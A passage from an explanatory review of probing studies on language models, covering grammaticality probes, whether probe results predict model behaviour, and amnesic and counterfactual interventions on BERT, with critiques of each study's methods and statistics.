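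In the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the probe chose correctly in about 84% of BLiMP pairs, compared with 78% for probability. The table shows some of the results for that model. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of correct choices on pairs, and the last two give the AUC for sentences scored one at a time. The Swedish and Russian tests have no pairs.

| Test | Pairs, probability | Pairs, probe | Single sentences, probability | Single sentences, probe |
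|---|---|---|---|---|
| English subject-verb agreement | 82% | 94% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| English polarity items | 68% | 80% | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| English "themselves"/"itself" | 98% | 96% | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| English ellipsis (omitted words) | 86% | 78% | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Dutch | 84% | 77% | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 65% | 69% | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Swedish | – | – | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Russian | – | – | 0.46 | 0.58 |

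On single sentences, the probe did better in every comparison. On pairs, the results were mixed. Probability did better on the Dutch pairs in all four models tested, and on ellipsis and "themselves"/"itself" in all six. This is roughly what Hu and colleagues' theory predicts. Probability works best when the two sentences in a pair share a message, so that the message's effect on their probabilities cancels out, and the probe's main advantage is that it seems to depend less on the message.

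The probe also partly meets Leivada and colleagues' demand for judgements of single sentences. But its comparison with the probabilities is uneven, because only the probe was trained with labels to detect errors, which gives it an advantage. An AUC of 0.65 or 0.70 also falls far short of the reliable judgements that people make.

A probe trained on crudely damaged English can detect subtler errors, some in other languages, which is impressive. Wang and colleagues tested probes trained on other languages in one model, and these transferred less well, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.60. They think English may dominate the models' internal representations. But they trained the non-English probes on the human-judged tests instead of on damaged text, so the difference could come from the training sentences.

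To check whether the probe was responding to meaning, Wang and colleagues used pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but not equally plausible. The probe was substantially worse than probability at identifying the more plausible sentence, as a detector of grammaticality should be. Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with probability (between 0.09 and 0.47, depending on the model and test), and adding probability as an extra input didn't consistently improve the probe.

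That last result may mean that probability has nothing useful to add, or that the probe already has access to it. Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments supports the second explanation. They trained a regression to predict a sentence's average log probability from the activations, and it explained 51% to 73% of the variation. Damaging a sentence usually makes it less probable as well as ungrammatical, so the probe could have learned partly from signs of low probability.

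### Training on likely errors and unlikely good sentences

Li and Kim tested this possibility using mass-mean probes, which depend only on the difference between two average activations. They took activations from the final layer of 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Before fitting a probe, they subtracted each token's average activation so that the probe couldn't succeed by recognizing the token at that position.

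The baseline was the same kind of probe fitted to shuffled labels. A probe counted as successful if it beat this baseline by at least five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. That is a low bar, and in five of the strongest models the successful probes averaged only about 67% accuracy in English.

In the first experiment, Li and Kim fitted probes to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested them on BLiMP. The probes succeeded on 13% of BLiMP's 67 sets in the smallest model, Pythia 14M, and on 94% in the largest, Qwen3 14B. When they scored the probes on sentence pairs, probability was up to 13.4 points more accurate than the probes in small models, but the probes were up to 6.9 points more accurate in some large ones. Some kinds of error were easier to detect with probes in nearly every model, and others with probability.

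They also checked where in the sentence the signal appears. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error becomes clear at "likes". Probes fitted at "dogs", where nothing is wrong yet, stayed within three points of the baseline. Probes fitted at the word that contains the error, or at the final full stop, detected it in all 25 models. So the probes weren't relying on an accidental difference earlier in the sentences. But "likes" is also an improbable word after "These dogs", so this control cannot separate grammaticality from probability.

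To test whether probes were only tracking probability, Li and Kim chose training sentences that made probability a misleading cue to grammaticality. The grammatical examples came from the least probable 20% of sentences, and the ungrammatical examples from the most probable 20%. A probe that tracked only probability would learn to call probable sentences ungrammatical and do badly on new sentences. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. When they made probability a helpful cue instead, accuracy fell by up to 2.6 points in some models and rose by no more than 1.5 in any. Except in the smallest models, nearly every probe that had succeeded with ordinary training sentences also succeeded with the misleading ones.

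Li and Kim's result is the strongest evidence in either study against Katzir's claim, at least for larger models. It shows that the direction separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences is not just the one separating probable from improbable sentences.

The direction also seems to be fairly general. Li and Kim fitted probes on each of 40 BLiMP sets and tested them on all 40, giving 1,600 combinations per model. At the final token, 94% of the combinations succeeded in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 8% in Pythia 14M. The success rate changed little when tests on the same type of error as in training were excluded, though accuracy was higher when the types matched. A direction learned from one kind of error therefore often helped to detect another. Behavioural scores cannot show this, because a model might do well on both agreement and polarity items by unrelated means.

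### Errors or surprises

The reversed training sentences rule out the probability of the *whole sentence* as the explanation, but the probes might still be detecting individual words that are unexpected in their context. A sentence with an error can contain such a word and still be probable overall, because it is short and its message is common. Wang and colleagues' random insertions would certainly have trained a probe to detect out-of-place words.

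The tests of plausibility count against this explanation, since implausible words are also surprising. Li and Kim tried their grammar probes on 26 sets of sentences that differed in plausibility, truth, emotional tone and similar properties. The probes succeeded in 11% of cases, compared with 56% for grammar probes tested on BLiMP. Li and Kim also fitted probes on plausible sentences and tested them on nonsensical ones, all of which, grammatical or not, contained a surprising combination of words. Average accuracy fell by only about one point.

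In a further test, they removed from the grammar direction θ whatever it shared with a direction φ for one of the other properties:

θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / φ·φ) φ

For example, if θ is (3, 2) and φ is (0, 1), then θ′ is (3, 0), which has no component along φ. The probes worked almost as well after this change. When Li and Kim instead removed the average of 26 directions for other kinds of grammatical error, the probes could no longer detect errors. So the different kinds of error share a direction that has little to do with plausibility or truth.

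These results make a general surprise detector unlikely, but they don't rule one out. A grammatical error may be more surprising than an implausible noun, and neither study matched the two for how improbable the critical word was. A stricter test would compare "likes" in "These dogs likes" with a grammatical but equally unexpected word in the same position.

Neither study ran its probes on networks with random weights, so it is also unclear how much of the signal comes from training. And the models may have learned something about grammaticality from explicit discussions of it. Li and Kim avoided chat models partly for this reason, but they acknowledge that ordinary training text can contain language lessons and linguistics papers, including the BLiMP paper.

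### Whether models use the distinction

Neither study shows that models use what the probes detect, because neither changed the activations and measured the effect on the output. Wang and colleagues found that a probe worked well with as few as about ten units selected from all the layers. Even random selections of the same size carried some of the signal. With so much duplication, a probe's success is little evidence of which units, if any, affect the model's predictions.

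The probes also use activations that come too late to affect the probabilities the model gives "like" and "likes". The models in both studies process text from left to right, so the activation at "likes" is computed only after the model has assigned "likes" a probability, and the activation at the final full stop comes later still. The probes therefore detect errors in text the model has already processed, whereas an agreement test measures which word it predicts next.

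If models do use this signal, they probably use it to predict what follows the error. Li and Kim mention a related theory that models learn to separate true statements from false ones because each kind tends to appear alongside more of the same. Errors may cluster in a similar way, since a text with one mistake is likely to contain others. Li and Kim say researchers could check this for models whose training data are public. If this explanation is right, pushing the activations towards the ungrammatical side should make a model more likely to write further errors.

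## Whether probe results predict behaviour

A network may not rely on a property that a probe can recover from it. One way to test this is to train a network on a task where the property is useless, then probe for it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built training sets for natural language inference in which one grammatical feature never varied. In natural language inference, a network judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the first set, they started with about 393,000 training pairs from a collection called MultiNLI and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense was the same in every pair, it couldn't help the network choose between the three answers. They built two more training sets in the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular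 objects.

For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on random MultiNLI samples of equal size, in which tense and number varied. They then probed each network's vector for a whole sentence. The words that carried the property in the probe's training sentences did not appear in its test sentences, so memorizing them would not help. These are the probe's scores, in percent, for an LSTM that averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

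| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across all the networks and properties, making the property useless never lowered the probe's score by more than 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a large amount of text. In a separate comparison using all of MultiNLI, the LSTM's score for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when it started with random vectors instead. But with random vectors, the score was again almost the same whether tense had varied in training (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

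Ravichander and colleagues filtered the sentences with an automatic parser and some simple rules, which agreed with the standard labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so some sentences with the wrong tense or number probably remained. They also ran an experiment with artificial data that they controlled completely, to study how networks come to encode properties that their task doesn't require.

In the artificial task, both "sentences" were strings of the letters a and b, and the second followed from the first if they began with the same letter. A random half of the strings also contained the letter c, inserted at a random position after the first letter. An LSTM learned the task perfectly, and a probe could tell whether a new string contained a c 90.3% of the time, although c was irrelevant to the task. In another version, c appeared only in strings that began with a, so it was a partial clue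 to the answer, and the probe scored 91.1%. The score reached 100% only when c fully determined the answer.

### Why a network keeps information it doesn't need

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the task, and unused information usually causes no errors. An LSTM updates its internal state after every letter, so a c leaves a trace unless the network learns to discard it. If the state has spare capacity, discarding the trace brings no benefit. When Ravichander and colleagues trained LSTMs with fewer units, probes detected c less accurately, while accuracy on the main task stayed the same. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to the activation it receives, so information about a word tends to persist until a later layer cancels it.

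Deliberately removing the information was difficult. Ravichander and colleagues trained a second classifier to detect c alongside the LSTM, and adjusted the LSTM to make that classifier fail. The classifier did no better than chance, but a new probe trained afterwards still detected c at least 94.5% of the time, so the LSTM still encoded the information in a form that classifier could not detect.

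Deciding what information a language model needs is harder, because it has to predict every word. In "The keys to the cabinet", the grammatical number of "keys" helps the model predict the verb that follows, and perhaps a pronoun in the next sentence, but not "to" or "the". A probe may therefore find number at a position where it has no effect on the model's prediction of the next word, even though the model uses it elsewhere.

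Ravichander and colleagues' results refute the general claim that a model uses any information a probe can decode from it, since one counterexample is enough. But they didn't test transformers, so their results can't show how often the inference from decoding to use fails in modern language models.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a similar control to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the prompt. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted which prompts would derail the model's responses, with a balanced accuracy that peaked at 0.87, where guessing scores 0.5. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a one-billion-parameter Llama model whose responses never derailed in this way. The prompts that derailed the larger model were more ambiguous than the others, and the small model encoded that ambiguity too. So more than half of the first probe's advantage over guessing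 may have come from information about the prompt that any competent model would encode.

### Probe scores and grammar in 32 models

Probes could still help predict behaviour even if models don't use some of what the probes find. For example, models whose activations give more accurate syntax trees might also tend to make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in 32 open models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters.

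Agarwal and colleagues trained three syntactic probes on parsed newspaper sentences. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, and the second was a variant that can only rotate and rescale the activations. The third, the head-word probe, chose each word's head directly, so it also had to get the direction of the link right. Using the layer that worked best for each model, they measured how accurately each probe recovered the trees of the grammatical sentences in BLiMP.

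A correlation between these scores and BLiMP accuracy might only mean that some models have better activations in general. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe on a task that doesn't involve sentence structure: predicting the distance between two words' vectors in GloVe, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The two words always had the same part of speech, so the probe could not use part of speech to predict the distance.

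They then fitted a straight line across the models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

| Probe | Slope (β₁) | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotating variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, on the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

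The structural probe's slope means that a model with an attachment score 10 points higher would be about 1.3 points more accurate on BLiMP, on average. If there were no relationship, a slope at least this far from zero would occur about 12% of the time. The probe's score explained only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models (adjusted R²). The control's slopes are not directly comparable with the others because its score is a correlation. The only statistically significant relationship was weak and came from a probe that did not measure syntax.

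Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis for 13 kinds of grammatical contrast, correcting for the number of tests. The only significant results for the syntactic probes were on anaphor agreement, where a word like "himself" or "themselves" must match the noun it refers to. The structural probe had a slope of 0.165 (p = 0.019) and an adjusted R² of 0.268, and the rotating variant did slightly better. The head-word probe had no significant result. For subject-verb agreement, all three slopes were negative, but none was significant.

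They suspect that the anaphor result is a fluke, partly because the control probe also had one isolated success. It predicted accuracy on irregular word forms (p = 0.009), for which sentence structure should hardly matter. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't explain the anaphor result. The control probe didn't predict anaphor agreement, and including it in the regression barely changed the structural probe's slope. However, the two successful probes are so similar that they provide little more evidence than one would alone.

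A whole-tree score includes many links that don't matter for the error being tested. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link is between "prints" and "aggravate". Agarwal and colleagues took four difficult sets of BLiMP sentences, two on agreement and two on question words and their gaps. They checked whether the structural probe had found the critical link and whether the model had preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time in most models.

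A match rate near 50% doesn't by itself show that the two outcomes are unrelated. Suppose the probe finds the link in 90% of sentences and the model prefers the grammatical version in 50%. The match rate must then be between 40% and 60%, however strongly the outcomes are connected. It would be more informative to compare the model's accuracy on sentences where the probe found the link with its accuracy on the rest.

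Another of their analyses comes closer to this by comparing, within each model, the attachment scores of sentences from pairs the model got right with those from pairs it got wrong. Only eight of BLiMP's 67 sets had five or more models with significantly higher attachment scores on the pairs they got right, and 41 sets had no such model.

### How much the missing correlation shows

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that syntactic probing "does not at all predict" performance on targeted tests, which is too strong a claim for a study with only 32 data points. Their slope and p-value for the structural probe imply a 95% confidence interval for the slope of about −0.04 to 0.30, so the data are consistent with no relationship, but also with three extra points of BLiMP accuracy for every ten points on the probe. By my rough calculation, a study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.5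 about five times out of six, but would miss a correlation of 0.3 more than half the time. The models also aren't independent, since 17 of them belong to just four families (GPT-2, Pythia, T5 and Llama).

BLiMP accuracy was also high across the models, which left less variation for probe results to predict. A relationship that is obvious between weak and strong models can disappear among models that are all fairly good. If every model encodes enough structure to get the verb right, encoding more won't help, and the remaining errors must have other causes.

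Adding weaker models would widen the range, but probe scores and behaviour might then correlate strongly just because both improve with model size. Li and Kim found that model size was the best predictor of how often their grammaticality probes succeeded, and larger models also tend to do better on BLiMP.

The test sentences impose limits of their own. BLiMP's templates have little structural variety, and probes are worse at recovering long or deeply nested links, as Diego-Simón and colleagues found. A model's average score on short template sentences may therefore say little about the links that cause errors elsewhere. (Agarwal and colleagues did at least find that their probes scored about as well on BLiMP as on newspaper text.)

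The choice of Universal Dependencies matters most for agreement. In a sentence with "have alarmed", the subject agrees with "have", but Universal Dependencies links it to "alarmed". Agarwal and colleagues had to leave such sentences out of the critical-link test, which reduced the two agreement sets to 236 and 345 pairs. With a scheme that links the subject to "have", they could have kept these sentences, and the scores might have been different.

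These limits don't turn the result into evidence that probes predict behaviour. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments on scrambled text, where the researchers created the difference in behaviour themselves, two models had almost the same probing scores but differed by 24 points on agreement. Together, the two studies are good evidence that a syntactic probe can't replace a test of what the model does.

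The weak correlation that Agarwal and colleagues found doesn't show that the models leave the trees recovered by the probes unused. All 32 models might use the trees equally and differ in grammatical ability for some other reason. A strong correlation would have made probes useful for predicting which models are good at grammar, but it would not have shown that the models use the trees, since better training data could improve probe and grammar scores separately.

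### Recognising a construction without applying its meaning

Comparisons across models can hide what happens inside any one of them, so another approach is to compare a probe with the behaviour of the same model. *Explaining pretrained language models' understanding of linguistic structures using construction grammar* (Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023) does this for sentences like "The better your syntax, the better your semantics". The second half of such a sentence depends on the first, though no individual word marks this dependence.

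They first tested whether BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa encoded the form of the construction. A logistic probe had to distinguish sentences built from phrases like "The harder the two cats fight" from sentences with the same words in a different order, like "The harder two fight the cats". The nouns, verbs, adverbs and numbers in the test sentences were new to the probe. From the third layer onwards, the probe could separate the two kinds in every model. On more varied sentences from the web, it was right at least 80% of the time from the middle layers on, though the choice of words gave it some help.

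The test of meaning used short arguments with a missing word. One began with "The stronger you are, the faster you are", followed by a matching sentence with "weaker" and "slower". The next premise was that Terry was stronger than John, and the model had to fill the gap in "Therefore, Terry will be [blank] than John".

A model passed if it gave "faster" a higher probability than "slower". The larger BERT model scored 37% with the sentences in this order and 67% when the first two were swapped, so it tended to repeat the more recent adjective. The smallest DeBERTa model's answers depended far more on the choice of adjectives than on the argument. When the researchers swapped "faster" and "slower" in the first two sentences, which reverses the right answer, it still preferred the same word in nearly every case.

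Weissweiler and colleagues conclude that the models recognised the construction but could not use its meaning. Their evidence is fairly clear for BERT but less so for the others. The larger RoBERTa model scored 56% and 68% in the two orders, which is better than chance. The article also gives conflicting figures for the extra-large version of DeBERTa, 48% in one table and 67% in another.

The researchers also tested OPT, a family of left-to-right models, by comparing the probabilities of "Terry will be faster than John" and "John will be faster than Terry". Most model sizes were almost always right when they gave consistent answers. But the correct sentence always named the two people in the same order as the sentence before it. When the researchers rewrote the test with "less strong", so that the correct sentence named them in the opposite order, the results reversed, because the models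 had mostly been repeating the order of the names.

These mismatches differ from the one in the artificial task with the letter c because here the probe tested for the form of the construction, while the behavioural test required an inference from its meaning. A model could therefore pass the first and fail the second without any hidden knowledge of the meaning. The models are also old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

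### Information in the sentence and in the answer

In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested probes and models on the same questions. They gave models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 families five kinds of yes-or-no task, including judging whether BLiMP sentences are grammatical. They then trained linear probes to predict the right answer from the activations, either at the tokens of the sentence being judged, a stage they call processing, or at the tokens of the model's reply, which they call production.

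Each task came in three formats: with the instruction before the sentence, with the instruction after it, or with four worked examples and no instruction. At the sentence tokens, probe accuracy varied by at most 0.7 points in either direction between formats. At the reply tokens, it varied by up to 2.2 points. (When the instruction comes last, it cannot affect the sentence tokens at all, because these models read from left to right.)

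Waldis and colleagues then compared probe scores with the models' accuracy using Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. The value was −0.15 for the sentence tokens and 0.62 for the reply tokens. On this evidence, what a probe can read from the sentence hardly predicts whether the model will answer well.

The strong result for reply tokens may be partly trivial. The activation at a reply token can contain the token's identity, so a probe may just be detecting whether the model has answered "yes" or "no". If so, the probe's predictions should match the answers most closely in the early layers, where an activation still reflects mainly its own token, and Waldis and colleagues found this pattern. The weak result for sentence tokens has a different limitation. The probe scores barely change between formats, so they can't explain much of the change in behaviour.

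Probe results and behaviour were more closely connected for grammar than for most of the other tasks. In item-by-item comparisons, τ on BLiMP was 0.37 for the sentence tokens and 0.56 for the reply tokens. On a test of world knowledge, the figures were 0.29 and 0.70.

Blocking attention from the instruction to all later tokens lowered the models' accuracy by 58 points, but lowered the probe's by only 0.8 points at the sentence tokens and 3.0 at the reply tokens. Some of the models' drop must come from losing the instruction to answer "yes" or "no", because any other reply counted as wrong. Blocking attention only from the instruction to the sentence lowered accuracy by about 4 points on average, though by 13 on BLiMP. Instructions therefore seem to matter mainly for how the models produce an answer, though less so for judgements about grammar.

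### Answers that a probe finds and the model doesn't give

The largest gap of this kind comes from a study of causal reasoning, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026). Ding and Zhang gave models short stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked yes-or-no questions about them. They trained a linear probe on stories that agree with common sense, then tested it on 80 questions about stories that contradict it. In models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the probe recovered the right answer at least 97% of the time, while the models' own answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

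Ding and Zhang say that the models encode the answer but fall back on common sense when they reply. Their figures suggest a simpler explanation for some of the models. DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter chat model and one of the Qwen models answered "yes" to every question, so each scored 47.5%, the proportion of questions for which "yes" was correct.

The probe's success is also hard to interpret. Each question had a counterpart that swapped cause and effect, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the right answer was partly tied to the format of the question. The probe could therefore have learned to predict the answer from the format. When they trained a probe on one wording of the questions and tested it on another, its average accuracy was only 67%.

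A stricter set of items was designed to separate direct causes from correlations and common causes. A probe on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model classified all of these items correctly, and the model also got them all right when it answered "yes" or "no". The results support the claim that the activations encode causal direction, but they show no gap between what the model encodes and its answers.

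In a variation on this test, Ding and Zhang found the opposite mismatch. When they left two related types of item out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8%, while the model still answered every question correctly. They reasonably treat this as the probe failing to generalise, because the model could do the task. Cases where the probe succeeds and the model fails need the same care, since the probe's success may come from what it learned from its labels.

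A model has hidden competence if it has an ability that something prevents it from showing. A probe's success does not establish hidden competence, because researchers trained the probe on the right answers and the model may contain no equivalent of the probe. Ravichander and colleagues' LSTM encoded whether a string contained a c but had never learned to use that information. Ding and Zhang found that shifting an activation along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the model's yes-or-no answers.

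Asking the model in another way gives better evidence of an unexpressed ability. When Ding and Zhang offered the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model a choice between two labelled options, one for each causal direction, it was right 98.8% of the time. It was right only 26.3% of the time when asked plainly whether one thing caused the other. The higher score shows, without a probe, that the model can report the direction under some conditions. But choosing between two directions may be easier than answering the original question, since the model might only have to match the order of events in the story.

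## Changing activations to test for use

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers run the model up to a chosen layer, remove or reverse the property in one or more activations, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the model uses the property, its output should change in the predicted way.

Almost any damage to a network makes its output worse, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence by itself that the network uses the property being tested. Researchers also need a comparison, such as an equally large change in a random direction or a sentence in which the property shouldn't matter.

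### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed everything about a property that a linear probe could find. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the direction that the probe uses from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does hardly any better than always guessing the most common label.
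5. Let the model make its predictions from the changed activations.

Steps 1 to 4 are called iterative nullspace projection. If θ is the list of weights in a probe, the projection that removes its direction from an activation h is:

h′ = Ph, where P = I − θθᵀ / ‖θ‖²

This is the same as h′ = h − (θ·h / θ·θ) θ, the operation that Li and Kim applied to their grammaticality directions. Afterwards θ·h′ is zero for every activation, so the probe gives the same answer for every sentence. After k rounds, the activation is Pₖ … P₂P₁h.

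The eight invented activations from the earlier comparison of two linear probes show how this works. A logistic probe with weights (2, −1) separated the singular subjects from the plural ones perfectly. For the activation (1, 0), θ·h is 2 and θ·θ is 5, so the projection subtracts 0.4 × (2, −1) and leaves (0.2, 0.4). Here are all eight:

| Subject | Before | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | (1, 0), (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 6) | (0.2, 0.4), (1.2, 2.4), (2.2, 4.4), (3.2, 6.4) |
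| Plural | (3, 0), (4, 2), (5, 4), (6, 6) | (0.6, 1.2), (1.6, 3.2), (2.6, 5.2), (3.6, 7.2) |

The activations now lie on a single line, with singular and plural alternating along it. The best new probe gets five of the eight right, still slightly better than guessing. But a second projection would remove the only remaining direction and turn every activation into (0, 0). A model given those activations would fail at any task, whether or not it used grammatical number.

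Each activation in the smaller BERT model has 768 numbers, so there is more to spare, but the losses add up over many rounds. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. They changed the activations after BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In this experiment the word was visible in the input, and BERT's accuracy before any change was 94%. The figures are percentages, except for the number of directions:

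| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
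| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

There is good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. With 12 tags, removing the property lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by only about four. Probes could also find the starts and ends of phrases quite accurately, but removing that information didn't lower accuracy, so BERT's final prediction step doesn't seem to use it.

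Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency relations, such as "subject" and "object", are important for predicting words. Their evidence is weak, because removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage as removing the directions that encode dependency relations. When they repeated the test with the words hidden, they removed 820 directions, more than an activation contains, and accuracy fell to 4.7% with either kind of removal, so this second test can't show whether BERT uses dependency relations.

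Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much damage removing a property did (p = 0.871). The article prints the correlation as 8.5, which is impossible because correlations run from −1 to 1. Recalculating it from the table gives about −0.09. With only six properties, the test could easily have missed even a strong correlation. The removals also differed greatly in size, so Elazar and colleagues decline to say which property matters most. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing evidence than the correlation that a property can be easy to decode and unimportant at the same layer.

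BERT's mistakes also suggest that it uses part of speech to work out what kind of word fits. With the words hidden, removing part-of-speech information cut its accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. If BERT uses part of speech this way, one would expect a large drop for determiners, since a sentence often leaves little doubt about a function word once its type is known. In some sentences it replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

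Elazar and colleagues then removed properties from earlier layers. When the words were visible, probes could read part of speech from every layer with more than 80% accuracy, but removing it did the most harm at layer 11 of 12. When the words were hidden, removing it did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, though probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. Removing phrase boundaries had the largest effects in the middle layers when the words were hidden, so BERT may use them earlier on even though its final prediction step does not.

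### Following number from noun to verb

Agreement is a good test for this method because a model can't reliably choose between "goes" and "go" without some information about number. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, applied amnesic probing to BERT, using the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected. They hid the verb and compared the probabilities of its two forms. They then removed number from the activation at the subject noun or at the hidden verb, one layer at a time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost (layer 0 is the word vectors, before the first layer):

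| Number removed at | Layer 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject noun | 32 | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Removing random directions never cost more than one point, except at layer 0, where it cost up to six.

BERT depends on information about grammatical number at the noun in its early layers and at the verb in its last three. That information must therefore move from the noun to the verb before layer 9. Lasri and colleagues place the transfer between layers 3 and 8, though they acknowledge that their method makes it hard to identify the exact layers.

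The results in between show that testing a single position can mislead. By about layer 7, a probe could recover nearly all the information about number from the hidden verb, but removing it there had no effect, apparently because later layers could supply it again. At layer 8, removing number from the noun lowered performance by only four points, and removing it from the verb had no effect. A researcher who tested only that layer might have concluded that BERT hardly uses number for agreement.

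Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention to find out how information about the noun's number reaches the verb. Blocking it in one layer made almost no difference. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when they stopped the hidden verb from attending to the noun over a range of layers, and by up to 40 when they stopped every word from attending to it. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, the information that "keys" is plural might move to "to" or "cabinet" in one layer and from there to the verb in a later one.

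BERT also encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs. When Lasri and colleagues learned the directions from nouns and removed them at the hidden verb, accuracy barely changed. It also barely changed when they learned the directions from verbs and removed them at the nouns. Someone who had learned the directions only from nouns could have found number with a probe, removed those directions at the verb, and wrongly concluded that BERT didn't use number there.

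### Reversing a property

If a model uses a property, removing that property should cause more errors. Reversing it gives a more specific prediction, because the model should then make a particular error.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) tested whether BERT uses its encoding of relative clauses to choose verbs. In a sentence like "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb should be "is", to agree with "skater". But if BERT treated the gap as part of the relative clause, "the officers love", it should prefer "are", to agree with "officers". The researchers edited the activation at the gap to encode being inside or outside the clause, and checked which verb BERT chose.

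They used iterative nullspace projection to find eight directions, w₁ to w₈, that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. Any activation can then be written as a part that has nothing to do with those directions, h_rest, plus an amount c of each direction:

h = h_rest + Σ cᵢwᵢ

A positive c means "inside" and a negative one means "outside". The two edited versions are:

h_inside = h_rest + α Σ |cᵢ| wᵢ

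h_outside = h_rest − α Σ |cᵢ| wᵢ

α sets the strength of the edit, and Ravfogel and colleagues used 4. If an activation has a component of −2 along a direction, that component becomes +8 in the "inside" version and −8 in the "outside" version. They learned the directions from past-tense sentences, where verbs like "liked" have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the directions were unlikely to contain information about grammatical number.

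Before the edit, BERT gave the wrong verb an average probability of 8%. The "inside" edit raised this by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7. The "outside" edit lowered it by no more than 2 points, but BERT was already right in most sentences. In the sentences where BERT had originally given the wrong verb the higher probability, the "outside" edit lowered that probability by up to 16 points.

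As expected, the edits had no significant effect on sentences without a relative clause, or on sentences where both nouns are plural, as in "The officers that love the skaters ___ nice", because the verb there is plural whichever noun it agrees with. Edits along random directions made only very small changes, which didn't follow the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly. General damage to the network can't easily explain all these results, so they are strong evidence that BERT uses clause boundaries to predict the verb.

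Probes at every layer could detect whether a word was inside a relative clause, but the edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers, 5 to 8. The edits therefore provide evidence of use for those layers only.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used a different method to reverse the structure of a whole sentence. They started with ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". If the woman saw both the boy and the dog, the missing word should be "were". If she saw only the boy, and "the dog" begins a new clause, it should be "was". They trained a probe to recover sentence structure and then kept its weights fixed while they changed the activations z in small steps:

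z ← z − η ∇L(f(z), s)

Here f(z) is the structure that the probe finds, s is the target structure, and L measures the difference between them. The gradient ∇L shows how to change z to reduce that difference, and η is the step size. After many steps, the probe finds s in the activations, although the words are the same. The remaining layers of BERT then predict the missing word.

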